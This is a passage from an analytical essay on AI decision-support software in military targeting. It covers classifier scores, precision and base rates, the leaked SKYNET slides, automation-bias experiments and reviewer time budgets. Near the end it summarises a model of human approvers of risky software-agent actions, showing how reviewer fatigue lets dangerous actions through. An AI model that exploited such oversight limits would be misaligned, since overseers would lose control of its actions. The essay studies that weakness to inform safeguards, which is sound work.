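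The arguments so far concern single decisions, but Renic and Schwarz worry more about what happens to people who make many of them. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken inhibitions against mass violence. Authorisation lets people treat the decision as somebody else's. Routinisation keeps attention on procedure and leaves few moments when a moral question could come up. Dehumanisation removes the victims from ordinary moral concern, and Kelman thought it also diminished the perpetrators, who stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

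All three could occur in the officer's operations centre. She may treat the software as an authority she isn't qualified to question, the queue makes approval routine, and a man appears in the queue as a numbered entry. Renic and Schwarz find precedents in the American drone programme, where an intelligence source said a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst" and colleagues stopped using his name. Barack Obama later said the programme's machinery had become too easy and he had imposed reforms. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy. A medic who served there recalled "a real incentivizing of death".

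These cases are good evidence that quotas and routines can erode restraint. They are weaker evidence for keeping people in the process, because people made the choices throughout and many of them did not hesitate. Renic and Schwarz accept that humans are not a foolproof safeguard, but argue that people at least have the capacity to recognise when to stop, which autonomous weapons lack. For decision support, the practical concern is whether people have any opportunity to use that capacity. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of people approving up to 80 targets an hour with systems such as Maven, which at the maximum rate leaves 45 seconds for each. Schwarz (2025) goes further in *On the new demise of ethics*, claiming that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from militaries in which artificial intelligence is becoming basic infrastructure. That claim is difficult to test, but anyone with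 the logs can measure the pace of approvals.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, blames the threat to proportionality judgments on a long trend towards quantifying war, in which decision-support software is the next step. The trend goes back at least to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored hamlets on security and government control using figures that were partly subjective and sometimes manipulated. A later example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. Reported values ranged from zero to thirty. The US military had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018.

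Dorsey worries that such a number comes to define what people regard as acceptable. A commander with a limit of ten may see an estimate of eight and feel no need to ask whether the target is worth eight lives, or whether waiting until evening would spare them. Software can spread this habit by producing more estimates more quickly and making them appear precise.

The cut-off values had a defensible purpose, though, which was to send difficult cases to a more senior officer, and a limit of zero is a severe restraint. A count can also draw attention to civilians whom planners would otherwise ignore. Walzer's tank factory example shows that judgment without numbers can be even more permissive, because planners can call whatever they want to do "not disproportionate". Dorsey accepts that the software can sometimes help to protect civilians. Her argument is more convincing against letting an estimate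 end the discussion than against having one.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The case for deferring to an automated system rests mainly on outcomes. People misidentify targets, and some commit atrocities. If a system makes fewer such errors, replacing its judgments with human ones will kill more civilians, and someone who insists on human judgment is partly responsible for those deaths. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* attributes the most compelling version of this argument to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues mainly that humans are notoriously unreliable and commit war crimes with frightening frequency. Heller adds a long list of cognitive biases and concludes that, for compliance with the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He objects to arguments from duty or dignity because they would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons caused fewer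 civilian casualties.

*War criminality* (2022), by the British campaign group Article 36, disputes the claim that prohibiting autonomous weapons would be morally counterproductive. The paper quotes a summary of Arkin's view that machines would not seek revenge or become angry or scared. This is a real advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. It matters less in an operations centre, where the officer is more likely to be tired or hurried than enraged. Renic and Schwarz also point out that some of the worst killing in history was calm and methodical.

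Schwarz and Renic dispute Heller's evidence that machines recognise objects well, which includes one company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy and another's of nearly 95 per cent for a weapons detector. They traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how a system would perform on camouflaged, partly hidden or deliberately misleading targets. This is a strong objection to the evidence, but better tests could answer it. Schwarz and Renic therefore also reject judging people and machines by the same standards of effectiveness. This second objection is harder to accept when the standard is how many civilians die.

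The outcome argument has a further weakness for decision support, whatever the quality of the software. An officer overrides a nomination by refusing to attack, so her overrides can reduce wrongful attacks even if they are mistaken more often than the software. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 buildings as weapons stores and is right about 950. The officer refuses to attack 100 of them, of which 70 are weapons stores and 30 are not. Her refusals are mistaken 70 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the software's nominations, but wrongful attacks fall from 50 to 20. Her refusals also leave 70 weapons stores standing.

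Leaving the judgment to a person can lead to civilian deaths. If an officer refuses to strike a launcher that is about to fire on a town, or if such refusals prolong a war and the added fighting would kill more people than mistaken strikes, deferring to the software may save lives overall. This argument is strongest when the software recommends holding fire. If accurate software indicates that a family is in the building and the officer attacks anyway because she trusts her instincts, she may kill them. A policy of deferring equally to recommendations to attack and to hold fire would ignore this difference.

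### When relying on an instrument is a judgment

People often rely on instruments without giving up their judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with collision-avoidance systems. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system. He can override it, and there are policies for when he should, such as when the other plane's pilot has clearly overridden his own. Deferring is responsible if the pilot has already met his duty to check, or have others check, that the system would let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent when it happened.

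The officer can rely on her software in the same way if she knows how accurate it is on this kind of target, in conditions like these. A high average accuracy on radars and airfields is weak evidence of its accuracy on houses. She doesn't have to run the tests herself, but she needs the results in a form she can understand, including the kinds of cases where the software fails. She also needs a check that doesn't depend on the same data, such as a recent photograph or an analyst who worked from other sources.

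Knowing the software's inputs also helps an officer decide what to do when she disagrees with it. Suppose she thinks a photograph shows a clinic. If the software has already analysed that photograph and has a better record than she does at reading such images, her disagreement is weak evidence that the software is wrong. But if the photograph arrived this morning and the software never processed it, she knows something the score does not reflect. If she cannot tell which situation she is in, she has no sound basis for deferring to the software or overruling it.

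In that position she should refuse the target or, if there is time, ask for more information. Approving it because the software is probably good, or because somebody must have tested it, would be an abdication of her duty. But others may share the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to inspect a system. If the software hides its sources, or her headquarters allows her 45 seconds per target, she has no real chance to judge the intelligence, and the people who made those choices share the blame for her failure to do so.

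## What a targeting score says and how often it is wrong

Suppose the officer's list now contains people instead of buildings, and she opens the entry for a man with a score of 87. Before relying on the score, she needs to know how many of the people on such a list are fighters. That depends on the software, the cut-off score somebody chose, and how many fighters there are in the population it searched.

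### From phone records to a list

A classifier is software that sorts cases into categories. Its developers turn each person's data into numbers, called features, such as how many phone masts his phone connects to in a week, how often he travels between two towns, and how many of his contacts are already under suspicion. They then supply examples that somebody has labelled as fighters or civilians, and the software finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. One common method, the random forest, builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a person's features and classifies him as a fighter or a civilian. His score may be the share of trees that classified him as a fighter.

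In that case, 87 means that 87 per cent of the trees agreed, not that the man has an 87 per cent chance of being a fighter. Developers can turn scores into probabilities by comparing them with known cases, a step called calibration, but the probabilities hold only for populations like the one those cases came from.

A person is put on a target list only if their score is above a threshold that someone has set. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains this for facial recognition, which may feed into targeting software. The algorithm returns only probabilities, and a higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more of the people it should find. Statistics alone can't determine where to set the threshold. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a loss function, which assigns a weight to each kind of mistake. Whoever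 sets the threshold is in effect deciding how many civilians to flag wrongly for each extra fighter found, perhaps months before the officer sees the list.

### Precision in a worked example

Precision is the share of flagged people who really are what the software says they are:

precision = fighters flagged ÷ (fighters flagged + civilians flagged)

The numbers in this example are invented. A territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 970,000 civilians, that adds 9,700 people, and precision is 73.6 per cent, so about one in four people flagged is a civilian. If it flags 5 per cent of civilians, that adds 48,500 people, and precision falls to 35.8 per cent. A small error rate lowers precision this much because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one.

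Precision therefore changes with the share of fighters in the population (the base rate), even if the software stays the same. If most of the fighters die or leave and only 3,000 remain among the same 970,000 civilians, software that still flags 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians has a precision of 21.8 per cent. A list that was fairly reliable at the start of a campaign can become mostly wrong if the campaign succeeds in reducing the number of fighters. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* gives a similar result for a simulated classifier, whose precision fell from 87 to 39 per cent when the share of positive cases fell from one in ten to one in a hundred.

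Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, imagined an extreme case in which a system searches a trillion events for ten terrorist plots and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent events. It would raise a billion false alarms for every real plot, and he concluded that such searches were useless. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a war in which 3 per cent of adults are fighters, but the example shows why a good test result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

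Statisticians disagree about which figure to report. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that when the thing sought is rare, people easily misread specificity, here the share of civilians whom the software correctly leaves alone. Specificity of 99 per cent sounds excellent, yet it still produced the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians. Other statisticians prefer error rates within each group because these describe the software itself, whereas precision also depends on where it was tested. A buyer comparing two products needs those error rates, but the officer needs the precision of the list in front of her.

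The same invented population shows what happens when somebody moves the threshold:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 970 (0.1%) | 93.9% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 73.6% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 48,500 (5%) | 37.0% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,500 fighters and 38,800 civilians to the list, so fewer than 4 per cent of the new entries are fighters. The average for the whole list does not show how low this share is. A headquarters that has run out of targets can always get more by lowering the threshold, but the share of fighters among the additions will be much smaller than on the list it already had.

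"90 per cent accurate" can mean several things. The software may find 90 per cent of fighters, which leaves open how many of the people it flags are civilians. It may be that 90 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. Or it may classify 90 per cent of all adults correctly, which is less accurate than flagging nobody if 97 per cent of adults are civilians. In a population of one million adults with that share of civilians, software that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly flags 97,000 civilians, and only 21.8 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. Journalists have reported a figure of 90 per cent for Israel's Lavender system, and its meaning depends on which of these quantities somebody measured.

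### What a reviewer adds

If a reviewer checks every entry on the middle list, removes half of the civilians and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the fighters, 25,650 fighters and 4,850 civilians remain, and precision rises from 73.6 to 84.1 per cent. Suppose the reviewer instead checks only that each target is male. If all the fighters are men and 3 per cent of the civilians on the list are women, this check removes 291 people, and precision rises to 74.2 per cent.

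Before review, the list contains 2.78 fighters for every civilian. Review multiplies that ratio by the share of fighters the reviewer keeps, divided by the share of civilians she keeps. The careful reviewer keeps 95% of the fighters and 50% of the civilians, which multiplies the ratio by 1.9. The man who checks only each person's sex keeps all the fighters and 97% of the civilians, which multiplies it by about 1.03. Someone who rejects a fifth of the entries at random spares 1,940 civilians along with 5,400 fighters, but the ratio doesn't change, so the people still on the list are no more likely to be fighters than before. The number of refusals is therefore poor evidence that review works.

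Human review improves the target list only if the reviewer uses information that the score doesn't already reflect, and only as far as that information separates fighters from civilians. Rereading the same phone records may correct a badly built score, but better software could do that too. An analyst who knows that a man on the list drives an ambulance adds information that no software could get from the phone records.

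In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm's inputs leave out. They applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients whose inputs to a standard risk score were nearly identical, then repeatedly swapped the doctors' decisions at random within the pairs. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should have fitted the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, although the risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the software and still know things that would improve its results.

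This doesn't mean she should overrule the software whenever she disagrees with it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment improved predictions in particular cases, which analysts could identify in advance. An armed force could in principle find out which kinds of entry its reviewers improve. But the study's test with doctors relied on knowing which patients had needed a hospital bed, and a force often never learns whether the man it killed was a fighter.

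### The error rates in the SKYNET slides

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely publish error rates. Leaked slides from June 2012, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), are an exception. In them, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, described an experiment called SKYNET. NSA analysts wanted to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They started with seven phones that known couriers used and looked for others with similar behaviour across 80 features of travel and phone use, instead of tracing the known couriers' calls.

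The analysts tested the method by leaving out each of the seven phones in turn, training the software on the rest, and checking whether it could pick out the one they had left out. They compared the couriers' phones with 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed to be innocent. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, a simple comparison with the average courier wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest reduced this to 0.18 per cent, and extra training examples reduced it further to 0.008 per cent.

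Even these small rates produce thousands of false positives when applied to 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18 per cent would mean about 99,000. The lower rate would mean about 4,400. Precision can't be calculated from either rate alone, because nobody knew how many couriers there were. If there had been 1,000, an invented number, the software would have found 500, and precision would have been about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 0.5 per cent at the higher.

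The NSA also made a rough check on the full population. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, 6 were "tasked", meaning that the agency was already monitoring them, against an expected 0.13 in a random selection. The slides present this as a 46-fold improvement. The agency had not been monitoring the other 94, but some of those may have belonged to undiscovered couriers, whom the exercise was meant to find, so 6 per cent isn't the precision either.

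In Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the data scientist Patrick Ball said that the experiment had very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that its results would be worthless if the analysts had used the same records for both. The analysts didn't do this with the seven phones, since they held each one back from training. But Ball was right that the sample was small. With seven phones, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

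The choice of comparison group also affected the results. The simple method did worse against phones that had stayed in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which were the ones the NSA wanted to search, than it had in earlier experiments. The extra training examples were also somewhat circular. Analysts collected phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, so travel helped decide who counted as a courier in the data, and the software then used travel to recognise couriers. The extra examples reduced false alarms but slightly worsened a measure that rewards ranking a held-back courier near the top.

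None of this shows that the NSA chose people to kill from the list. The slides call the results preliminary, and Nextgov reported that SKYNET's purpose was unclear. A second set of slides, which the American Civil Liberties Union summarises in *SKYNET* (2015), includes a stage of "analytic triage" after the automated analysis. The published rates still show how a list can be mostly wrong even when the false alarm rate is less than one in ten thousand.

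### What enters the score unseen

A training label records what somebody believed about a person at some point. If an informant wrongly named a man five years ago, the software is trained on the accusation as if it were a fact about what fighters are like. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because testers who use the same labels will count it as a success when the software flags him again. Labels also go out of date, for example when a fighter leaves the group or passes his phone to his brother. ICRC observations on decision support warn that enemies who deliberately change their behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. Labels for buildings can also be out of date, as the record was in the case of the Minab school.

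Missing data are harder to notice, because a score looks just as complete when the software lacked important facts. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon) describes this problem in attacks on infrastructure. Aid often travels by informal routes that no database contains, so a model can underestimate the harm of cutting them while its output still seems objective. When the potential target is a person, the missing fact may be their occupation. A doctor who drives between villages at night and takes calls from wounded fighters may have phone records much like a courier's. The ICRC gives the related example of police officers, who carry weapons legitimately. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) argues that bias is likely to be subtler than policy debates suggest, and that it may affect the duty to take precautions most.

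The definition of a "member" can change the result even if the scores stay the same. An armed group that governs territory may employ clerks, teachers and traffic police. Suppose that 7,000 of the 27,000 "fighters" on the middle list do only such work, and the people who labelled the data counted them as members. Testers would still report a precision of 73.6 per cent, but only 54.5 per cent of the people on the list would actually fight.

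### Why membership does not settle the legal question

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker may target every member of an armed group or only those whose lasting role is to fight. A developer who chooses the training labels has to adopt an answer, possibly without knowing the dispute exists. The officer then receives a score for "membership" that may rest on a broader definition than her legal adviser would accept.

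SKYNET's results show that a person can resemble a courier without being a lawful target. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The presentation labelled him a member of a terrorist group, according to the archive entry for the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012). Zaidan had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders, and a reporter who does that will travel and communicate somewhat like a courier. The software arguably found the pattern it was built to find, but journalists are civilians in the law of war, and they don't lose their protection by travelling to meet the people they report on. Even for a real courier, somebody would have to establish what he carried and whether that amounted to taking part in the fighting.

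According to the ICRC, an attacker who relies on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy their obligations. A score can still be useful, since commanders have always acted on uncertain evidence and a well-tested score may be more reliable than an informant with a grudge. But it is only evidence that a person resembles members of the group. The officer still has to find out what that person does in the group, whether he still does it, whether he is the one now holding the phone, and who else is in the house with him.

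## Why reviewers approve what a machine recommends

An officer can know that a score of 87 doesn't settle whether a man is a lawful target and still approve him within a minute. She saw the score before any other evidence, and more entries are waiting. Approving him takes one click, but to refuse she must find and write down a reason. If she refuses and he turns out to be a fighter, people will ask her why. The last forty entries also looked fine. Any of these can lead her to approve him without properly judging the evidence, and fixing one may not fix the others. More time, for example, won't help an officer who fears blame for a refusal.

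Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two types of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation that one could have checked, as when the officer approves a civilian as a target because of his score. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no warning, as when she overlooks the clinic next door because the software didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm, is called algorithm aversion.

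### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

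In the easier rounds, where participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures are low partly because they include trials in which the algorithm was right. When the algorithm was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to its answer in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. All these figures exclude cases in which participants had already made the same mistake and the algorithm then confirmed it.

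Cadets also changed their answers more often when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they had read that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Officers should also distinguish between systems that have been extensively tested and those still being tested, although doing so didn't help the cadets because the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

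Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to artificial intelligence may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The public's score is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference between the groups' results remained after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against skill as the explanation. The cadets also had three more years to get used to such tools, because they took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

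The same study is good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than young civilians do, but weak evidence that either group dislikes algorithms. It reports that both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure can't be a measure of distrust, because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so participants would have had to reject correct advice nine times out of ten. The figure seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, and many of them kept it because the algorithm agreed with them.

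The civilians came from an earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's factual questions about the technology correctly, so the evidence about real experts is thin. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could leave an officer more inclined to defer than no course would.

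### When there is nothing to check

People deferred far more in two experiments that gave them no way to check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission run with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

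When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said when introducing itself that it could be wrong.

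Much of this was reasonable given what the participants believed. They were unsure of their answers, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who disagrees with a better judge should usually defer. The participants were wrong to assume that the robot was better, but they had little chance of finding out because nobody told them which answers were right. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. Few people would notice the difference between this robot, which disagreed with the laboratory group in six rounds out of twelve, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time, which would have disagreed in about four.

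An officer who sees only a label and a score is in a similar position, while the cadets had a guide to compare with the aircraft. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this to explain the whole gap between their results, but it fits the view that a reviewer without the underlying evidence has little basis for questioning a recommendation.

The robot also influenced participants when it agreed with them. They almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although the agreement was random. This may matter more in an operations centre than reversals do, because nobody is likely to look again at an entry on which the officer and the software agree. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people move. It may flag a civilian who walks with an assistive device,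 and a reviewer who shares the developers' assumptions about normal movement will see nothing wrong with the flag.

The recommendation can also become an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, lists several experiments that found anchoring among jurors and judges. Most laboratory studies of reliance on software probably understate the effect, because participants commit to an answer before they see any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a step-by-step procedure of this general kind. The officer, by contrast, usually sees the score first, so she may never form an opinion of her own to compare with it.

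Reasons can make a recommendation more persuasive, even on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 165 people, some of whom heard an "AI", actually recordings played by a researcher, give answers that most people would reject. The answers had more influence when they came with a sentence or two of justification, nearly as much as those of six actors posing as fellow participants. Yet in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants doubted the machine's moral understanding and none reported following it blindly. Both findings may hold, because people don't always notice what has influenced them. A record of what an officer decided when the software was wrong is therefore better evidence of her independence than her assurance that she makes up her own mind.

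### Silence, effort and blame

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in automated cockpits and described the problem as using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly. In 1999, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design.

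*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students had to keep a target centred while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced what needed doing. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events that required a response, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though their instruments contradicted it.

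The students did this without trusting the aid much. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, but it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. Warning an officer that the software is imperfect may therefore change her beliefs about it without making her more likely to check its recommendations.

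Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. This complicates any argument for removing such software, because a force that switched it off would avoid these errors but might make more errors in total. Average scores don't show which mistakes the software prevents and which it introduces, so the force would have to find that out.

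Checking also takes more effort than agreeing. To check a gauge, the students had to look away from the task that demanded most of their attention, but they could follow the aid by just pressing a button. The difference is greater for the officer. She can agree and move on, but to disagree, she may have to open the folder, compare dates, ask an analyst and defend her conclusion. Software that presents its reasons doesn't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demanding.

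When a system has a good record, checking its recommendations seems less worthwhile. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 95 of every 100 target nominations are correct, most of an officer's checks will find no error. She may reasonably check less, and total errors may still fall because the software makes so few. But she is then less likely to notice if the software starts to fail, for instance because the enemy has changed its behaviour. She may also overestimate the software's accuracy, because she may never find out that she mistakenly approved a civilian as a target.

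The effect of blame on her decision is harder to predict. Psychologists have generally found that people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the outcome is the same. This should make the officer cautious about approving an attack, since approval is an action and refusal is not. Participants in the drone experiments showed some of this caution, as they were less willing to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one. But when the software has already proposed the target and everyone expects approval, approving can seem like the default and refusing like the act that needs explaining. She can point to the score if she approves and the target turns out to be a civilian, but if she refuses and he later attacks her own side, there will be a record that she overruled a correct warning. None of these experiments put participants' careers at risk, so they don't show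 how strong this pressure is.

### When people overrule the software

Judges who receive risk scores behave differently from the students in the simulator. The scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges frequently overrode such recommendations, and saw no evidence of general over-reliance. In Virginia, one tool's influence on sentences declined over time. Laypeople in one laboratory study were also hard to persuade, changing their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

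These overrides did not clearly improve decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. They made wrongly restrictive and wrongly lenient decisions at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. This gives little support to the idea that a person and a machine together decide better than either alone. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool's own recommendations were wrong more often than the unaided judges' decisions and were too harsh in imposing cash bail, so the trial doesn't show that the judges should have deferred to the tool.

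In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case reports. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the recommendation meant longer sentences for black defendants.

Visible failures can also make people too sceptical. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on teams of people and AI systems, describes trust as dropping quickly after a failure and recovering slowly. One publicised mistake could therefore lead officers to ignore good warnings, including warnings that civilians are present. Disregarding a machine can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, their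 combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

Courtrooms probably encourage more disagreement with a recommendation than operations centres do. A judge usually hears from a defence lawyer whose job is to argue against detention, but nobody argues for the man on the officer's list. Yet an older study found that judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges follow prosecutors and overrule software, their independence may depend on who makes the recommendation, and a military nomination may carry the authority of an intelligence agency.

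### How far the laboratory results apply to war

The percentages from these experiments are poor estimates of how often officers will approve wrongful targets. In the aircraft task, the researchers made the advice wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot gave random answers. No serious armed force would accept software that unreliable. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military threat detection. Nobody would die if participants were wrong, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

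Training and the knowledge that people will die may make an officer more careful than a student. Stress, rank and lack of time may have the opposite effect. The cadets' results support the first possibility, but cadets answering a 12-minute survey work under different conditions from a tired major on night duty. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a parallel study with pilots, so expertise in a task does not remove it. Trained people can probably make both types of error, and they probably do better when they can check the advice. Only tests on a particular headquarters' own staff and software could establish how often these errors happen there.

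Experiments on individuals can't capture the effect of orders either. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may show no automation bias, because her superiors decided that she should defer to the algorithm.

### The time budget and reviewer fatigue

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments made ten or twelve decisions each, but a headquarters may have to make hundreds in a day. Suppose it has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours and always has 20 reviewers on duty. That gives 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of reviewing time, or 28.8 minutes for each target. If two reviewers must agree on every target, each has 14.4 minutes to review it.

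These are upper limits, because they leave no time for meals, handovers or questions to an analyst. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes a staff of 60. If the headquarters has only 20 reviewers and each works eight hours, they have 9.6 minutes per target, or 4.8 if two must agree. Hard cases need far longer than the average. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the risk that a pilot who must choose quickly from a list produced by software will overlook that one entry is a civilian aircraft.

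The budget leaves out earlier work, though. Staff may have spent months vetting and legally reviewing targets prepared before a war, so a short check on the day doesn't prove that nobody examined them. But it leaves the final reviewer little time to notice what has changed since. The number of targets alone also doesn't explain the very short checks that journalists have reported. At 20 seconds each, the time reported for some checks in Gaza, one person could review all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

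Extra time helps less if the reviewer is too tired to use it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this problem for software agents that need a person's permission to take risky actions, such as deleting files. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has done a set number of reviews, called her capacity. With each further review, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. Turan applied the model to 125 sample actions. With a capacity of 50, 39 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when she reviewed everything. When she reviewed only the 72 per cent of actions that the software rated riskiest, 22 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software approved the rest by itself.

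A headquarters can reduce the load on reviewers by dropping weak nominations before anyone has to review them, so the load does not justify letting software approve some targets without review. Lowering the threshold for nominations increases the load, which tires reviewers when there are more civilians among the nominations for them to find.

Under the same formula, an extra safeguard can backfire. If 20 people do all the reviewing, each handles 50 targets when one approval is enough and 100 when two are required. With a capacity of 50 each, reviewers never tire under the one-approval rule and catch every wrongful target. Under the two-approval rule, they start to miss some after the fiftieth. If wrongful targets are spread evenly through the queue, about 15 per cent get past both reviewers, even if the reviewers' mistakes are independent and either can stop the attack.

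This is a model, and Turan says the fatigue curve is an assumption that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which makes a second opinion look less useful than it is. With enough staff, two reviewers could well be safer than one, but their mistakes may not be independent, particularly if both see the same score on the same screen. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring the same simulator. The pairs made no fewer errors of either type, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to do. Telling participants to verify the aid's directives made no significant difference either. Explicit training about automation bias reduced errors of commission from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

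## When courts treat a score as the decision itself

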